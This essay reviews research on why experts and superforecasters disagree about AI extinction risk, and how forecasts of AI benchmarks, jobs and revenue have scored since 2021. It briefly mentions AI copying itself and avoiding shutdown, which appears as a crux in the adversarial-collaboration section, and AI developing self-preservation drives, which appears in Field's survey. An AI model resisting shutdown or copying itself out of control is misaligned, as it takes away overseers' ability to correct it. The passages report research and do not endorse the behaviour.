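| AI causes human extinction by 2100 (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | 3% |
| Year by which "advanced AI" is as likely as not | 2060 | 2046 |

"Advanced AI" meant a single system that could, among other things, pass a demanding two-hour Turing test and answer questions well in many fields.

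Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only a small part of the eightfold gap on extinction, so most of the gap must come from different expectations about what would happen afterwards. In a survey after the tournament, which Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 and the median AI expert gave it 20%. AGI here meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound change.

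Some of the disagreement may not have been about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risks. Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

The exact figures are not very reliable. Superforecasters gave a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that AGI exists, but only a 13% chance that AGI would exist by 2070. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in...") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute thought the question format would affect tournament participants less, since experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.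 That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could considerably change a forecast of 0.38%.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither side had changed the other's views much. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds. Superforecasters did converge with one another, and according to Hadshar the spread of their predicted dates for advanced AI fell by 38%. The spread among AI experts rose by 35%, though only nine of them answered the question.

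Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on long-run questions, where they faced little risk of soon being embarrassed by a wrong answer. In support, they found that people strongly concerned about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run. The first finding is weak evidence, because someone who believes that AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people would also give extreme forecasts for 2100 and ordinary ones for 2024, even without this bias. The second is stronger evidence, because it is a mistake about other participants' opinions, which the tournament could check.

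The format may also have been to blame. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, former participants described slow written exchanges with a dozen mostly anonymous people, and one said they often waited more than a week for feedback. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample. Concern about AI is common among effective altruists, and 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

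The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so comparing the two groups' records could not settle which to believe either.

### Looking for a decisive question

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, with fewer participants who had more contact with each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned experts spent a median of 31.

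The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, but the sceptics had little to do with that drop. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to the risk after GPT-4 came out.

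The main task was to find cruxes. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind, and Rosenberg and colleagues wanted ones with an answer by 2030. To value a crux, a participant estimates how likely a "yes" is, and then how likely a catastrophe would be after a "yes" and after a "no". In one of their examples, a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a "yes" at 20%. A "yes" would lower the first figure to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their likelihood, the two results have to average out to the present estimate:

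0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

Weighted by their probabilities, the possible upward and downward changes must cancel out. Otherwise, the participant would already expect to end up with a different estimate and should adopt it now. The question's value depends on the size of the likely change, here 18.8 points after a "yes" and 4.7 after a "no", or about 7.5 points on average. A question like this is roughly 5% to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half of each group found a question that was this informative for them.

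But an informative question may move both sides in the same direction, so Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much of the gap each crux should close. The crux that should close the most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments for such behaviour but would take a demonstration seriously, while the concerned participants would be reassured if years of progress passed without one. Even so, the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

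The 5% figure is for one question, and learning the answers to several before 2030 might close more of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues could not say how much more, because they did not know how closely the answers are related. They also point out that if a single question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

### Agreement about the near future, and about the distant one

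Many subjects of public argument about AI turned out to be poor cruxes, including progress in many particular abilities and the economic effects of the next few years. XPT had produced a similar result. The participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators.

The two groups in the adversarial collaboration also agreed that very capable AI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group gave a median date of 2045, and the sceptics gave 2450. Some sceptics thought that many tasks would still need people, or that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive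 ones to do severe harm.

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics a 30% chance to a set of severe outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The sceptics spread this risk more evenly over the period. If they had spread it completely evenly, their 30% would imply a chance of less than 3% before 2100.

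So the sceptics thought the risk was real. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity as to a 25% chance. Someone with these views could have signed the May 2023 statement without changing their forecasts.

### What each side takes for granted

Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the remaining disagreement to different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. Concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents.

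Both arguments rely on past cases and have an obvious weakness. No machine more capable than people existed during the centuries of slow change, and mammoths did not design the humans who hunted them. Participants could understand and fairly summarise each other's comparisons without accepting them.

The groups also differed over how far to trust a long chain of reasoning. If an argument has six steps and each has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before, the whole argument has a 26% chance of being right (0.8⁶). This is a good reason for caution, but the conclusion can still be likely if other arguments support it. Six steps also can't give a figure as low as 0.12% unless some of them are very doubtful.

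Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute attributed the disagreement among machine-learning researchers to four differences of mindset. In his view, many of them confuse cautious predictions with cautious decisions, wait for an unmistakable alarm, expect AGI to resemble the systems they already know, and think about extinction in the detached way people think about myths. He illustrates the confusion about caution with Yudkowsky's example of a toll bridge. Someone cautiously forecasting its revenue would assume half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer would design it for ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. Similarly, a prediction that AI will change little is cautious as a forecast but not as a basis for decisions.

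This is one person's impression of a field, and Bensinger expects a disaster, so he was looking for reasons why others failed to see it. A reader replied that many researchers give abstract arguments so little weight that extinction is not among the outcomes they consider. If the reader is right, the probabilities these researchers give in surveys mean very little, which is a fair warning about the extinction estimates in the AI Impacts surveys.

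### Does unfamiliarity cause low concern?

Sceptics may disagree because they don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this explanation on 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

Field found two clusters of belief. In the first, AI is a controllable tool. People who thought that future AI would have no goals of its own also tended to think that users could always switch it off and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent. People who thought that advanced systems would develop a drive for self-preservation also tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. But these are clusters of statements, not of people,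 and Field counted any correlation of 0.25 or more. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in another, so many people must have held a mixture of views. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. At least 19% must have agreed with both, perhaps because they feared weaker systems.

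The least concerned respondents also knew the fewest terms from AI safety. One of these was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different final goals would seek the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which cannot be right if 37% knew at least a little about it.) Respondents also had gaps in machine learning itself, and 41% knew at most the name of Markov random fields, a standard tool in the field.

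Field concludes that better communication should begin with these concepts. That would help if ignorance of the arguments causes low concern, but the correlation would look the same if unconcerned people see no reason to read about the subject, or if joining a community that worries about AI both teaches people the terms and makes them worry. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship that Field himself took part in, and people who choose that work are bound to be both familiar with the concepts and concerned.

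The adversarial collaboration is evidence that ignorance is not the main cause of the disagreement. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, could summarise the other side's case well, and still put the risk at 0.12%.

A study of newcomers gives a different picture. On 11 March 2026 the physicist Greg Kestin hosted a public event at Harvard with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35. They polled the audience before and after on the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming that nobody did much to restrain AI companies. Eighty-nine people answered both times, choosing from seven ranges of probability. One of them had known nothing of the subject before,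 and the rest divided as follows:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

After an event of about an hour, the average for the whole audience had risen from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers.

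Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who choose to attend such an event are not typical, and that some may have felt pressured to give the answer the speaker wanted. Kestin and Soares were also the two people on stage. They had no comparison group, and a poll taken immediately afterwards cannot show whether the change lasted. Above all, the study doesn't show whether the newcomers moved closer to the truth, or whether an hour with an eloquent sceptic would have moved them as far the other way.

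Before the event, people who knew the arguments well gave no higher estimates than people who hardly knew them. This shows that familiarity and concern don't always go together, but the audience was self-selected, so it doesn't refute Field's correlation.

### Taking the arguments apart

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) analyses the arguments made in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews that includes many AI researchers and executives. Two language models each broke down every guest's statements about the effects of AI into conclusions and premises. A third model compared the two versions with the source and produced a final one. The premises were of five kinds: facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values.

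The models then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, over 9,000 pairs in all. Where the conclusions conflicted, they looked for premises that could not both be true, and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were settled. For each kind of premise, Koçak and colleagues compared its share of the root disagreements with its share of all the premises in the arguments:

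| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The speakers therefore disagreed mainly about how AI would behave and what would happen, and much less about current facts or what was desirable. For example, Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and other AI systems to help block attacks, just as new defences followed earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can keep a self-modifying system safe forever, and that an extinction would leave no chance to try again. Optimists tended to treat AI as something people design, and pessimists as something whose behaviour emerges, which resembles Field's distinction between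 tool and agent.

Some disputes about AI take a different form. People arguing about jobs disagreed mostly about forecasts. Those arguing about AI companions seemed to disagree more about values and definitions, such as whether a relationship with a machine can be genuine, though Koçak and colleagues had too few cases to be confident of this.

Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. Still, three quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise that the models had to infer. The low share of factual disputes also depends partly on how the models labelled claims. For example, they classed LeCun's claim that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs as a fact, but he and Yampolskiy disagree about whether that history is a guide to superintelligence. Podcast guests may also leave out their real reasons, so the method cannot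 show why they hold their views.

Fisher and Severini reach a related conclusion from the history of ideas. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who think AI will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil think the change is inevitable, while weak ones such as Bostrom think it is likely. The camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and how technology develops over the long run. Measurements of today's models cannot settle, for example, Kurzweil's claim that although every individual technology eventually levels off, a new one always takes over, so overall progress keeps accelerating.

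Fisher and Severini are right that technical knowledge alone doesn't decide such questions, and that a belief in inevitability encourages companies to race. But their typology fits the forecasting studies poorly. The "sceptics" in the adversarial collaboration gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in almost every area by 2100, so most of them would count as weak transformationalists. They also named observable events that would change their minds.

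### Facts, concepts and starting points

The camps in these studies largely agreed about the present and the next few years, so ignorance of current facts is unlikely to be the main cause of the dispute. Differences in concepts matter more. "Skeptic", "AGI" and "catastrophe" had different meanings in different studies, and a person who pictures AI as a tool will interpret the same test result differently from one who pictures it as an agent. But most of the gap would remain even if everyone agreed on definitions, since participants in the adversarial collaboration answered identical questions and still differed by a factor of more than 150.

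People who start with different probabilities can still disagree after interpreting new evidence the same way. Suppose a sceptic and a concerned person see evidence that both consider ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it is not. Each should multiply their odds by ten. A sceptic at 0.12% would move to 1.2%, and a concerned person at 20% would move to 71%. Both would have reasoned correctly, yet the gap between them would have grown from 20 percentage points to 70. Only a lot of strong evidence, or a change in their starting probabilities, would bring their estimates close together.

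None of these studies establishes where the starting points come from. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups in the adversarial collaboration was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that participants would see such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence, but people who only wanted to agree with their friends would have given the same answer.

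## From 2021: how forecasts and doubts scored when they came due

Forecasts about AI that have come due since 2021 show that doubters discounted predictions of its capabilities too much. Most forecasters, and superforecasters especially, expected lower scores on standard tests than AI systems went on to achieve. The doubters were more accurate about real-world effects. People who predicted when machines would replace drivers, radiologists or office workers were mostly far too early, although even enthusiasts underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow.

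### The contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy, competed for $5,000 per benchmark. One benchmark, MATH, contains competition maths problems that are not multiple-choice. Another, MMLU, contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two test whether a program can recognise actions in videos, and objects in images altered to fool it.

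| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Altered images | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best MATH score when the contest began was 6.9%. Forecasters expected just over 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly fast, but a system reached that score three years early. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the results for both MATH and MMLU lay in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions.

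The forecasters had some excuses. Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day of the deadline, so a one-day delay would have made the MATH forecast look much better. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty people could express. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to predict MATH scores for 2026 using software without that limit. The group gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% even by then. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that forecasters could have looked at earlier benchmarks. On one of them, scores had risen from 7% to 49% within a year of its release.

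Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. When his group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. But he had no recorded forecasts from such researchers, and the next round partly changed his mind. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked the public forecasting site Metaculus about level with himself, followed by the AI experts in the XPT tournament, the XPT superforecasters and then Hypermind. He was ranking his own forecasts alongside the others, and because XPT had asked about 2024 and not 2023, he compared its forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus instead of with results.

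He thinks the experts did better this time partly because they made an effort. The doubts he had heard a year earlier were hallway remarks, whereas in XPT the experts were asked for numbers and offered a small reward. If he is right, a researcher's offhand scepticism is a worse guide than the forecast they would write down.

Some people also had information that others lacked. One forecaster who took part in both contests skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score months before the public did.

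### A tournament with no overall bias

Forecasters underestimated some measures of AI progress and overestimated others. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) pooled those 69 questions and found no bias in either direction. Benchmark scores rose faster than forecast, but computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly below the forecasts, but chance could explain the difference.

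This is consistent with AI doing surprisingly well on tests while its wider effects lag behind. Prieto sees problems with that reading. Some questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers published in six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, or very soon after.

The forecasts were not very good. They scored 0.70 on average, compared with 2.17 for all questions of the same type on the site. Higher scores are better, and someone who treated every outcome in the allowed range as equally likely would score zero. When forecasters expected too much, they tended to be badly wrong.

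### XPT's results

XPT had a far more sceptical group to test. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, including four about AI's performance on difficult tests. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
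| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups thought every one of these outcomes unlikely, and the superforecasters were further off on all four. The last column gives likelihood ratios, which measure how much better one set of beliefs predicted an event than another. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios:

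2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

The experts' figures imply about a 1 in 500 chance that all four would happen, compared with about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. Someone who trusted the two groups equally beforehand would now be more than 98% sure that the experts were the better guide to AI progress.

But the outcomes were not independent. The same improvements in language models raised the scores on all four tests, so a forecaster who failed to foresee them was marked wrong four times for one mistake. If the four tests always rose together, they would count as one question, and the ratio would be about 3 to 1. If they counted as two independent questions, it would be about 8 to 1. Nobody knows exactly how closely the tests are related, but two of them are about mathematics and all four depend on language models, so the true ratio is probably much closer to 3 than to 65. That is still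 evidence in the experts' favour, but not enough to dismiss superforecasters on every question about AI.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. The experts were again more optimistic about climate technology, which made their forecasts there less accurate. Their median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

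Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two very simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the present trend will continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours such rules. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still not clearly better than extending the trend.

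Accuracy on the 38 questions did not correlate with beliefs about long-term risks. This was a weak test, because most of the questions were not about AI and the two camps had largely agreed about the near future. The questions due in 2030 should be a better test. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### A hard coding test, and a group that expected rapid progress

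Experts kept underestimating AI after these results were known. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveys repeatedly, to forecast the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

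The apparent jump of four years' progress rests on only a few problems. A reader noted that the set contained just 15. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two. The four best earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so part of the jump came from one model doing what several could already do separately. Forecasts also varied widely around the median, and a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

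A group with much bolder expectations did better on benchmarks. The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people, recruited mostly through social media and its newsletter, about what AI would achieve in 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results:

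| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

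They were almost exactly right about two benchmarks, moderately wrong about two and much too low on Cybench. Some had forecast low Cybench scores because they thought companies would not want to advertise a model's hacking ability. They expected too much only on SWE-bench Verified, and faults in the test may explain some of that. An OpenAI audit in February 2026 found faulty tests in at least 59% of the 138 problems (out of 500) that models most often failed.

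These forecasts looked only a year ahead, which makes them easier than XPT's. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) notes that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and that OpenAI announced its o3 model during that period. o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so people who answered after the announcement had a large hint.

The group's success in forecasting benchmarks also does little to support its belief that human-level AI is near, because respondents who expected it by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. People who agree on how fast scores will rise can still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for a date decades away. They disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI.

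Even people who expect rapid progress can be too cautious about capability. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third of the 421, made new predictions in January 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that by early March her forecast for the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked clearly too low. She also thought she had been wrong to predict that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but when she checked, she found the case more ambiguous.

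### Revenue, risk and public concern

AI Digest's respondents did worse at predicting effects outside the laboratory. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion. That figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The respondents' forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year.

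Revenue is a better measure of usefulness than a test score, since customers paid for the product. But $30 billion is only about a thousandth of the roughly $30 trillion the American economy produces each year, far too little to show that AI has transformed society. Enthusiasts could therefore underestimate AI's commercial growth and still be wrong about how soon it will change most people's work.

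The forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Some predicted more than 5% because they thought job losses and safety worries would attract much more attention. The question only covers people's top concern, though, so someone who worries about AI can still name the cost of living.

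Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Many doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people without expertise. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge the respondents by.

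### Jobs and cars

The best-known failed forecast of this period is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones, although regulators have approved hundreds of AI products for reading scans. In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Besides reading scans, radiologists examine patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for a diagnosis, so software that reads one type of scan well does not replace them.

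Makers of driverless cars have a worse forecasting record. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 predictions by company executives that Brooks collected in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, some as much as seven years earlier, and by his count none had come true.

However, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, does carry passengers in taxis with nobody at the wheel, and it had an estimated 1,800 cars in five American cities by August 2025. Brooks does not count them as fully driverless, because remote staff can tell a car what to do when it gets stuck. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for help at dark traffic lights that the staff could not keep up, and the waiting cars blocked junctions. The executives' forecasts were far too early and promised more independence than Waymo's cars have, but sceptics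 who thought driverless taxis were a fantasy were also wrong.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted more boldly in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) scores the first part as a miss. Amodei said in October 2025 that it had come true inside Anthropic. But the company's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* reports that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the company's new code in May, so even Anthropic may not have reached 90% eight months after the six-month deadline.

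The same post puts the share in the low single digits before February 2025. Amodei's date was wrong, but a prediction of little change would have been much further off. The share of code overstates the effect on programmers' jobs, because programmers still have to decide what to build and check that it works.

Forecasts about other office work failed more completely. Early in 2025 Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, said AI agents would soon start a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. The computer scientist Cal Newport writes in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that no other type of work got anything like the tools programmers had. In one of his examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes trying to choose a value from a menu on a property website and failed.

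### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Even people who use AI every day can be wrong about its effect on them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI on each of 246 tasks.

| Estimate | Change in time taken when using AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the trial | 24% less |
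| Programmers' belief after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

In METR's study, programmers took about 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it, but afterward they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts whom METR asked in advance had expected it to cut the time by nearly 40%.

Sceptics often cited this result, but it applied to early-2025 tools and to people who already knew their code extremely well. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now seemed to take about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both estimates were uncertain enough that AI might have made no difference. METR thought both estimates probably understated the time saved, because some programmers no longer wanted to take part, or to submit certain tasks, if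 they might have to work without AI.

The second trial therefore weakens the claim that AI slows programmers down, but it doesn't make their own estimates of its effect any more reliable. AI companies survey their employees about how much faster AI makes them, and some forecasters use the answers to predict when AI will automate research. An error as large as the one in the first trial would make those predictions much too early.

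### Scenarios graded before the end

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might automate its own development and surpass people by the end of 2027. In 2026 members of the group estimated that progress had run at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. If progress continued at 75% of that speed, AI able to replace a leading company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027.

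They also reported clear misses. Their largest error was about public concern, which had not risen on the survey measure they chose. The Chinese government had not merged its companies' AI projects, although it does in the scenario, and American companies' security was worse than the scenario assumed. The forecasters had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the start of the scenario.

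This is a good record for such a detailed forecast, but its authors chose the measures and graded it themselves. The results so far also cover the less controversial part of the scenario. Other forecasters who expected rapid benchmark gains in 2025 were right too. The scenario's most disputed claim, that AI research will accelerate dramatically once AI does most of it, has not yet come due.

A scenario is also different from a forecast of the most likely date. Lifland, one of the co-authors, had a median date for AGI several years after 2027. If the scenario fails, critics can fairly say that its timeline was too early, but not that every co-author thought AGI by 2027 was more likely than not.

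Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" that AGI by 2027 was plausible. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its main predictions as three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The clearly wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall behind. Predictions graded "on track" could still fail, so the tally does not yet show that Aschenbrenner was right. The scorecard states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes the grades harder to adjust later.

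### How the sceptics scored

Rodney Brooks has kept the longest public record of any sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about driverless cars, robots and space travel, and he has reviewed them every year since. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. He considers them largely accurate and, if anything, slightly too optimistic. For example, he predicted that no robot able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would be in use before 2028. Nobody has reliably demonstrated a robot doing even one of those tasks.

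His caution about robots and cars was far more accurate than the executives' promises, but his format makes it easy to be right. A prediction of "no earlier than 2027" counts as correct whether the event happens in 2027 or never. He gave that date for electric cars reaching 30% of American car sales. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so his prediction counts as correct even though he expected much faster growth. He also gives no probabilities, so readers cannot check his calibration.

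He scores some of his own predictions generously. He predicted that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as having fulfilled this, although they are deep learning. He also predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked in a major American city before 2032. He admits that Waymo offered what looks and feels like this in San Francisco eight years early, but he does not score it as an error because of the remote staff and some limits on where the cars stop. He has created a category called "hemming and hawing" for such cases. He is consistent in applying the same strict definition to the executives, but a neutral judge might well have marked him wrong.

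In a later update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) relaxed his definition for one prediction, which could only make it easier to prove wrong. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and he now counts services with remote staff. Waymo would have to expand from about ten cities to fifty in 2027 to prove him wrong. He also settled seven predictions before their deadlines, judging six correct and one too optimistic.

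Gary Marcus makes shorter-range predictions. Marcus (2025) contrasted his predictions for the year with Elon Musk's guess, from April 2024, that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025. Musk was wrong by any ordinary standard. Marcus said with high confidence that AGI would not arrive in 2025, and that no system would solve more than four of the ten demanding tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct and predicts that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027 either.

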